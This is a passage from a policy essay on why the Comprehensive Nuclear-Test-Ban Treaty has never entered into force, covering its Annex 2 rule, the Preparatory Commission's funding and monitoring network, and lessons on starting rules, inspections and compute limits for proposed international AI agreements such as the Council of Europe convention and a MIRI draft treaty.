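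If the rule had required any 65 ratifications, the absence of Britain, France and Russia would hardly have changed the date. The 65th ratification would have come on 30 November 2000, and the treaty would have taken effect at the end of May 2001. It would have had no nuclear-armed members, like the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A simple count makes it almost certain that a treaty will take effect, but it doesn't ensure that the important states join.

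An approaching start date might also have persuaded states that stayed out to join. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before it took effect, when American officials could warn that staying out would mean losing influence and exports. Under Japan's proposal, the test ban would have been in force for four weeks when the Senate voted on it in October 1999.

That would probably not have changed the result. The treaty won 48 votes and needed 67. Its opponents worried about the reliability of American warheads and about cheating, and a seat on the Executive Council would have addressed neither concern. No American industry stood to lose sales either. Opposition continued into 2016, when 34 senators, just enough to block a treaty, sent the White House constitutional objections to its plan for a Security Council resolution on the treaty, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished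 business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

Earlier entry into force would have affected Russia most, if it had still ratified the treaty. Russia would have broken Article IV when several of its stations stopped sending data in August 2019. To withdraw in 2023, it would have had to give six months' notice and explain why, instead of simply revoking its ratification. Other parties, though not the United States, could also have asked for inspections on its territory.

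### Would the United States and China have signed, paid and hosted stations?

A looser rule is only better if the treaty and its monitoring network would have survived it. The first danger is that the negotiations would have failed. Patricia Lewis, then director of UNIDIR, wrote in the foreword to Johnson's book that states accepted the clause because they believed they could not otherwise agree on a treaty. Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia had rejected even Ramaker's compromise, and would presumably have opposed more strongly a rule requiring only 65 ratifications, from any states. Johnson doubts that any of the nuclear-weapon states among them would have abandoned the treaty over a slightly less rigid clause, but the 65-ratification rule would have been much less rigid. If she is wrong, a looser rule in 1996 would have meant no treaty, and so no Commission and no network.

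If the text had survived, the United States and China would probably have signed. As under the strict rule, signing would not have bound them to the ban, and they could have put off ratifying for as long as they liked. The United States had already signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force.

Funding the permanent organization would have been harder. Signatories pay for the Commission, but only parties would have owed dues to the permanent organization. The United States covered about a quarter of the budget, so without its contribution the other members would have had to pay a third more each. The treaty would have entered into force two months after George W. Bush took office, and his administration opposed it. In reality, that administration withheld on principle only the American share of funding for on-site inspection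 work, about $800,000 a year. It also fell behind on the rest, and by May 2007 the United States owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times. Officials in Vienna warned that they could not finish the network without the money. If the United States had had no legal obligation to pay, opponents of the treaty would have found it easier to stop its payments altogether.

On the other hand, paying for data would have suited the American intelligence officials who valued stations in China and Iran, and members would have wanted the money. It is unclear whether Congress would have paid for an organization it had refused to join.

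The entry-into-force rule matters less for hosting stations, because the Commission already relies on the consent of host countries. Carlson expected provisional arrangements for countries that had only signed, which would have put them in much the same position as every host today. China might have moved slowly under those arrangements, but it took twenty years to get its first certified station anyway.

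Carlson thought it "highly unlikely" that the ratifying states would choose to start without the United States, because of its importance to the ban and to the budget. That judgement was about 2019, when doing so would have required a deliberate and controversial decision. Under a rule requiring only 65 ratifications, the treaty would have entered into force automatically, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

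So the treaty could have entered into force without the United States and China, but with less money and authority. States such as Japan and Australia were choosing between that treaty and a provisional network that included both powers. It is not clear that they chose badly, though few of them knew in 1996 that they were making this choice.

### How strict is 44 out of 44?

The rule was demanding even if nearly every state on the list was likely to ratify. Suppose each state decides independently and has the same chance of ratifying. If that chance is 98 per cent, the chance that all 44 ratify is 0.98 to the power of 44, or about 0.41. The right-hand column gives the chance that the treaty starts if any 42 of the 44 are enough.

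| Chance that each state ratifies | Chance that all 44 do | Chance that at least 42 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64% | 99% |
| 98% | 41% | 94% |
| 95% | 10% | 62% |
| 90% | 1% | 17% |

Each of the 44 states would have to be about 98.4 per cent likely to ratify for there to be an even chance that all of them would. But if each of the treaty's 188 signatories had only a 50 per cent chance of ratifying, at least 65 ratifications would be practically certain.

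But states do not decide independently. Pakistan waits for India, and Russia says it is matching the United States. Links like these make it easier to get all 44 ratifications than the table suggests, as long as the leading states are willing. In the extreme case, where 43 states copy one leader that is 95 per cent likely to ratify, the chance that all 44 ratify is 95 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if each state were equally likely to ratify but decided independently.

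The same links make a small allowance for missing states much less useful. An allowance of two is enough if two governments happen to have trouble with their parliaments, but not if an American refusal leads China and Russia to refuse too. The table's 62 per cent for the American proposal to accept 95 per cent of the listed states is therefore too optimistic.

The 44 states were also far from equally likely to ratify. Most of the doubt was about a handful of governments, which a single average for all 44 obscures. As Carlson points out, the Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred 35 of the 44 from testing, so requiring them to ratify added little. All of these 35 except Egypt and Iran have ratified, or 94 per cent. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France have ratified and not withdrawn their ratification.

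Still, the length of the list was itself an obstacle. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states had ratified at once, Egypt and Iran could still be blocking the treaty today, though they might have been easier to persuade once Israel had ratified. Without those two, the treaty would still have had to wait for states that had no nuclear weapons to test. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ratified in 2004, Viet Nam in 2006, Colombia in 2008 and Indonesia in February 2012, more than 15 years after the treaty opened for signature.

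The working draft included a list from Pakistan that named only the eight states whose plans the treaty would restrict. That list would have avoided this, but it would not have brought the treaty into force, because at most three of the eight have ever ratified it.

### What signatories get without ratifying

A state that has signed the treaty gets the network's data, a vote in the Commission and jobs for its nationals. Until the treaty takes effect, ratifying adds almost nothing except a part in the consensus at the conferences on entry into force, and Israel has influenced the text there without ratifying. An opponent of the treaty in Washington could reasonably ask what the United States would gain by ratifying.

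Officials in the Bush administration made a version of this argument in 2007, when the United States lost its vote over unpaid dues but still received the data. One official said, however, that no Americans could work for the Commission until the United States paid. Carlson reports the view that it is politically and legally unsustainable for the United States to expect the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify the treaty, though it has done so for thirty years.

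However, there are good reasons to doubt that these benefits caused the delay. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the secretariat was two and a half years old and had only begun to build the network. One of the senators' complaints was that the United States could not detect small tests, so a better network should have made ratification easier. The Bush officials wanted to keep the option of testing. The free data made them worry less about losing a vote but was not why they opposed the treaty.

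India, North Korea and Pakistan are even harder to explain this way, because they have not signed and so get no data, votes or posts. Of the 188 signatories, 179 have ratified, although they could have had the same benefits without doing so. When Carlson counted in March 2019, 168 states had ratified, including Russia. Twelve more have done so since, all of them outside Annex 2. The provisional arrangement gave large countries little reason to ratify, but it did not stop small ones from doing so.

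The Commission could in theory change this by giving data only to states that ratify. In practice it would risk losing American money and the stations in China, Russia and the United States, on which the quality of the data depends. This is the strongest sense in which the arrangement sustains itself. The hold-outs stay involved because it requires little of them, and requiring more would put the network at risk.

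Hold-outs such as China and Egypt do contribute money in return. Both had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, according to the CTBTO. If the treaty had entered into force without them, they would not have owed this money.

### What the provisional body has kept going

Even if the Commission has given governments an excuse not to ratify, closing it would deprive them of evidence they could not easily get elsewhere. When North Korea tested in February 2013, 94 of the seismic stations in the Commission's network detected the explosion. Lassina Zerbo, then the head of the Commission, said that member states had the data more than ninety minutes before North Korea announced the test. About 55 days later, a station at Takasaki in Japan picked up xenon that matched the explosion. Zerbo said that no national system, not even the most advanced, had managed this (quoted by SIPRI).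 He had an interest in saying so, but the network clearly did better than in 2006, when the United States found radioactive debris first.

The Commission's role in preventing tests is harder to judge. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association credits the treaty with ending an era of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing before there was a treaty to sign, so the treaty cannot have caused their moratoria, though it may have helped preserve them. No signatory is known to have carried out a test explosion since 1996, although the United States now accuses two of them of doing so.

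A test that governments expect the network to detect would do political damage to the country conducting it, whether or not the treaty is in force, although a very small explosion might escape notice. Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but that he believed the White House was still exploring how to do so (Arms Control Association). He also said that progress on the nine missing ratifications had "ground to a halt". Restraint in testing and the stalemate over ratification have lasted together. That would be expected if governments regarded the moratoria as good enough, but also if the major powers simply did not want a binding ban, and the record does not show which explanation is right.

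### Would a treaty in force have solved the money problem?

The Commission's provisional status might explain its frozen budget and late payments. The chemical weapons treaty is a useful comparison because it has been in force since 1997 and the United States is a full party to it.

Its organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is also short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Work on destroying banned munitions in Syria was also at risk. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) states that the United States had halted funding for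 finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The Preparatory Commission ended 2025 with about a sixth of its dues unpaid. The OPCW was missing a larger share, but its figure is from late November and some members pay in December, so neither organization is clearly in better shape. The comparison does show that a treaty in force does not guarantee American payments. The Commission's rules on late payers are stricter, since a member loses its vote after a year, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention it loses its vote only when it owes two full years' dues.

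The problem extends beyond weapons treaties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in 2026 that the UN itself faced "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid. In August the United States planned to pay $725 million towards its large debt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Stricker (2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the Trump administration was reportedly limiting money for two non-proliferation agencies whose work the State Department had praised.

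Entry into force does change what an organization may do with its money. The OPCW can resume inspecting its members once it can pay for inspections, but the Preparatory Commission has no right to inspect, however much its members pay.

American arrears may also lead other countries to withhold their dues from the Commission, as officials in Vienna feared in 2007. In August 2026 the European Union asked all members in arrears to pay "without further delay", according to The Brussels Times.

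## What does the test-ban experience imply for AI agreements?

Governments have begun to discuss international agreements on AI, and whoever drafts one will have to decide when it takes effect. The test ban's negotiators left that question to the final weeks. One binding AI treaty already exists, but it is not yet in force despite its lenient entry-into-force rule. A much more ambitious 2025 draft has no such rule.

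### Existing texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is used, but it sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become. Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from the organization's member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, it would take effect on 1 May.

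By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified, and China and Russia have not signed. The test ban had 21 ratifications two years after it opened for signature, so a lenient rule does not necessarily make governments ratify quickly.

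Researchers have drafted agreements that would restrict AI much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has fifteen articles with commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until that can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

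The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Some near-frontier models needed slightly more than that in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. The United States and China form the first Executive Council, decide by consensus and pay the regular budget. Other states can join the agreement, and the Council can later admit some of them as members.

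None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force, but three depend on the date it happens. Article V gives parties 120 days from that date to find their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Article XIV schedules the first review for three years after that date. Article II sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before entry into force.

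The omission is understandable, since Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the details. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't specify how it enters into force takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented. If 30 governments negotiated the MIRI draft and adopted it unchanged, any one of them could hold it up.

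In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a hypothetical cap on the computing power used for training, signed by the NATO states and China, would end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke also warns that if the cap could end only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state would have considerable influence over how long the cap lasted. Article XIV of the test ban gives each of 44 states similar influence over when the treaty enters into force.

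### What the arms control studies conclude

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how states have checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure, but some weaker predecessors did. IAEA inspections of declared sites, for example, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

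For AI, Baker recommended that governments and companies develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and that they build "an initial, incomplete verification system" whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will existed. Neither recommendation covers when an agreement should take effect. Baker mentions in footnotes that the test ban is far from entering into force, and that states can legally host its monitoring stations anyway.

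The Preparatory Commission is the kind of early system Baker recommends, and its record partly supports that advice. It detected all six North Korean tests without a treaty in force. But its largest gap is the lack of inspections, which it cannot carry out until the nine remaining required states ratify the treaty. An early system for AI would need a way to gain powers that does not depend on those governments.

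*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA, the START nuclear arms treaties, the chemical weapons organization, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. Its summary gives five lessons, on verification, the distribution of power, secrecy, technical change and shared benefits, but none on how agreements start. The paper does mention that START II never took effect because of disagreements between the United States and Russia. All the other arrangements took effect, so the comparison offers more evidence about running an agreement than about getting one started.

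### Which states must ratify?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped advancing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates suggest that an AI agreement should require very few states to ratify it before it takes effect. It could start with the United States and China, which would then have about two years to bring in or restrain everyone else. A long list of required states like Annex 2 would let dozens of governments delay an agreement that could work for a time without them.

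The argument for requiring every major rival to ratify before an agreement takes effect is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear tests. By October 1996 the United States had not tested for four years, so joining a ban without China would have meant giving up an option it was not using. A cap on AI training that left Chinese companies free to continue would end American companies' lead within months, and few legislators would accept that. Chinese leaders would presumably reason the same way. Requiring both countries to ratify protects whichever does so first, as Pakistan wanted the test ban to do.

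A test-ban treaty that required only American and Chinese ratification would still not be in force. A shorter list of required ratifiers removes unintended vetoes, such as Colombia's, but leaves the ones that matter most. Treaties between two states can also stall for years or never enter into force, as happened with START II. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976 but did not ratify it until 1990.

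The MIRI draft would also let the United States and China block inspections after the agreement takes effect. A challenge inspection, made at short notice at a suspected site, needs consensus in the Executive Council, so each state can veto an inspection of itself as long as the Council has only two members. Under the test ban, 30 members of its 51-member Executive Council could order an inspection. The MIRI draft compensates with continuous monitoring of declared facilities and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts, but inspections would matter most at undeclared facilities.

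Negotiators could set different entry-into-force rules for different duties. A register of large data centres, reports of serious incidents and outside testing of models could start after a handful of ratifications. These duties are useful even if few states take part, and a government gives up little by accepting them if its rival stays out. The cap on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined. Some delegations made a similar suggestion in 1996, that a state might ratify on condition that a named rival did too.

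Under a provisional AI agreement, governments might stop at the easy duties, as the test ban's signatories have. That risk seems worth taking, because the alternative may be no agreement at all.

Whichever states must ratify before the agreement takes effect, it should specify what happens if one of them revokes its ratification before then, as Russia did with the test ban. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters, but only after the agreement takes effect. A clause could make each ratification irrevocable for a fixed period, though some governments would then wait longer to ratify.

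### Would a list based on computing power go stale?

Annex 2 still names the states that had reactors in the mid-1990s. A list of the states with the most AI computing power would go out of date much faster. Chips usually last only a few years, and Finke reports that one frontier data centre was built in about four months, the fastest so far. A country could become important to the agreement while other countries' parliaments were still debating it.

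There is also no public register of AI chips like the IAEA's reactor lists. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counts for the United States or the host country.

A percentage rule like the Paris Agreement's would avoid naming anyone. If the agreement needs states with a share T of the world's AI computing power, a state can block it alone when its own share is larger than 1 − T. Suppose the United States had 60 per cent, China 20 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent:

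| Required share | Share above which a state can block alone | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | United States |
| 75% | 25% | United States |
| 85% | 15% | United States and China |

With a threshold of 55 per cent, the United States could also start the agreement on its own. A threshold of 85 per cent would require both the United States and China without naming either. The rule would also adjust as countries' shares changed. If China's share fell to 10 per cent, China would lose its veto, and a third country that grew past 15 per cent would gain one. But governments would argue over every measurement, and some would have an incentive to overstate or hide their chips.

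Control of chip production changes more slowly than ownership of chips, so a list of required ratifiers based on production would stay current longer than one based on ownership. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. But China would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty between states, so a clause that required Taiwan to ratify could never be met. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could instead accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

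A short list of named states is cruder than a percentage but easier to apply, since everyone can see who is missing. Its main weakness is that it may need correcting. Unlike the test ban, an AI agreement could let ratifying states change the list before entry into force, perhaps by a large majority. Some governments would object that this alters terms they had already accepted, so the agreement would have to include this power from the beginning.

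### Waivers and deadlines

A long wait for entry into force would weaken an AI agreement even if every government behaved well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. A system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²⁴/3ᵗ FLOP after t years. The table applies this rate to the time other treaties took to enter into force. At signature, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

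| If the agreement took as long as | Wait | FLOP then needed for the same result | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 6 months | 5.8 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 year 8 months | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 3 years 4 months | 2.6 × 10²² | 19 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 9.4 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
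| Kyoto Protocol | 6 years 11 months | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 9 hours |

If an AI agreement took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, a developer could by then match the banned system with a training run too small to need approval, on a chip cluster too small to need monitoring. This assumes that training keeps getting more efficient at its recent pace, which it may not. The MIRI draft tries to stop those gains by banning research into more efficient training, but that ban would also begin only at entry into force.

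The draft also lets people keep using models that exist when it takes effect, so any company that expected the date would have a reason to finish its largest training runs before then. If the draft copied the test ban's 180-day gap between the last required ratification and entry into force, a company would have enough time to build a data centre and begin using it.

A waiver or a deadline could shorten the wait. Jaap Ramaker proposed a fallback in June 1996 that would have let the treaty take effect with fewer members after five years. An AI agreement could use a similar clause, but the period would have to be closer to one year. Hold-outs would then know that refusing only delays the agreement. But if the missing state is the United States or China, the others may not want a cap on training without it, and a government that fears being bound alone may refuse to sign. Ramaker's answer was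 to let a state postpone its own duties until the original condition was met, which could also work for AI. Hold-outs must also not have control over the fallback, which they would have had under the American waiver of 1996.

Another option is a lapse date, after which an agreement expires if it has not entered into force. This would prevent an endless provisional state and force governments to decide, but it would also let opponents block the agreement by waiting. With a ten-year lapse date, the test ban would have expired on 24 September 2006, fifteen days before North Korea's first test. For AI, a fallback with fewer members seems better than expiry, at least for duties that are useful even if some rivals don't join.

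### Provisional application with an end date

States could close the gap between signature and entry into force by agreeing to apply an AI treaty provisionally from the day they sign it. They could also limit this period to, say, two years, to push parliaments to decide. Neither the GATT's provisional protocol nor the Preparatory Commission's founding resolution had a time limit.

Finke's analysis of time limits shows their drawback. If AI companies expect a limit to expire, they can spend the period preparing for a larger effort afterwards, and everyone with a stake in the outcome can concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. A lapse would then set off a burst of training. Governments worried about this might keep renewing the arrangement, leaving it permanently provisional, which the end date was supposed to prevent.

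Domestic law is a bigger difficulty. The MIRI draft requires governments to ban training runs by private companies, and in many countries only a legislature can do that. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies through a 1998 law, the year after ratifying it. They also suggest that the American constitution might require compensation for owners forced to move their chips. An exception for existing laws, like the GATT's, would leave out the draft's most important part, the cap on training.

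Provisional application would suit measures governments can already carry out themselves, such as reporting their own large training runs, sharing information about data centres and using existing export controls. An American president could probably agree to much of this without the Senate, but the next president could end it just as easily.

### Inspectors with their own legal basis

The Preparatory Commission can't inspect because the treaty that bans tests also creates the inspectors, and it has not entered into force. The IAEA has its own founding statute. It began work a decade before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as Baker notes, was already checking that some nuclear exports served peaceful purposes. That treaty's drafters could therefore assign the checking to an existing organization.

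An AI inspectorate could start the same way. Its statute would need only a few ratifications, and each government could then sign its own agreement to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear example and expect several separate agreements in practice.

Inspectors would be harder to replace with remote sensors under an AI agreement than under the test ban. A seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even when analysts know where a data centre is, they cannot tell from satellite images whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues conclude that, with current technology, either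 inspectors must watch continuously on site or the chips must be switched off. Secure monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop.

Much of this work has to happen before the agreement starts. The MIRI plan expects governments to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, install cameras and train staff in advance, so that monitoring of the largest sites can begin on the first day. If a single treaty created both the inspectorate and the ban, nobody would have legal authority to prepare for inspections in other countries before it took effect.

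Governments and companies have reason to resist inspections, since inspectors at a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first strategic arms talks because it feared espionage. Governments might also decide that inspections alone are enough and lose interest in the ban.

A weak first version of an agreement can also last. The IAEA gained stronger powers to look for secret sites only after Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, and many states have still not accepted those powers because they are optional. An AI statute could reduce this problem by letting the inspectorate's members extend its powers by vote. This would make some governments slower to join but would avoid another full round of ratifications each time the technology changed.

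### Benefits for members only

Test-ban signatories get nearly all of the Commission's benefits without ratifying, whereas the MIRI draft ties the main benefit to membership. Only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. They would need the Executive Council's consensus even to sell chipmaking equipment to one another, in case a state joined, built factories and then left. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say members could cut off that access too.

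The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that such rules can work, since the prospect of losing exports and influence helped win over the US Senate. Wasil and colleagues also found that agreements use shared benefits to attract members. For a country that imports its chips, access to them could be worth far more than seismic data.

The threat of a chip cutoff is much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States and its allies supply most advanced chips, so Washington would be the one withholding them. China already faces American export controls and has begun to build its own supply chain. Cutting off a hold-out would also push its chips out of the monitored system, much as the Preparatory Commission could lose its stations in a hold-out country by denying it data.

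An agreement has no parties until it enters into force, so negotiators must decide what signatories get before then. They could give signatories full access for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, and then end it for those that had not ratified. Such a cut-off would probably not have persuaded the test ban's hold-outs to ratify, but it would be easy to include in a new agreement.

### Where the comparison fails

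All five nuclear-weapon states had stopped testing by the time the test ban opened for signature, whereas AI companies are still developing more capable systems. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Thirty years of provisional operation has been tolerable for the test ban because almost all the testing states have refrained from testing anyway. A provisional AI body could end up monitoring AI development without any power to slow it.

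Governments also run nuclear tests themselves, whereas private companies train most leading AI systems. A government that ratifies an AI agreement is therefore promising to control the behaviour of others. The Council of Europe's convention lets each party choose how to do this. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Ratification could therefore affect companies differently in each case.

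An AI agreement could count a ratification toward entry into force only once the state had passed the necessary laws and signed an inspection agreement. The Treaty of Tlatelolco similarly required its members to conclude agreements with the IAEA. But each extra condition gives governments another reason to delay.

An explosion is easy to define, and the test ban's central rule needs no updating. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so their draft limits computation instead. Because computation is only a stand-in for ability, the limits have to change as methods improve. In urgent cases, the draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Council must approve. Neither that official nor the Council would exist before the agreement entered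 into force, so signatories would need a provisional body with authority to update the limits. Otherwise, the agreement might be obsolete by the time it took effect.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be how useful a partial agreement is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been useful even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so one determined outsider might make an AI agreement fail completely. This is why their draft agreement authorizes members, as a last resort, to sabotage or even bomb AI facilities in states that have not joined.

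India objected in 1996 to a clause that placed no legal duty on it. Many governments would object far more strongly to this one, and it might make the agreement harder to start. If the danger is smaller or builds up more gradually, an agreement among some of the leading states would still be valuable, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was. The choice of starting rule therefore depends partly on how large the danger from AI is and how quickly it builds up, a disagreement that treaty history cannot settle.

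### The initiatives of late 2026

Three diplomatic efforts in November 2026 show how far governments are from needing any of these clauses. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

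On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

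A political declaration needs no ratification, so it avoids the test ban's problem. The Paris Call took effect on signing. But no government has a legal duty to keep its promise, and nobody has the right to check whether it does. If the Manchester Compact or the UN framework takes the same form, its entry-into-force rule will not matter.

The question will come up again if governments want binding limits or inspections, and a one-year timetable would leave little time to settle it. The test-ban talks alone took more than two and a half years. Britain, which insisted on the strict rule in 1996, could use its G20 presidency to put the question on the agenda at the first meeting, before any country has a reason to use it as leverage.
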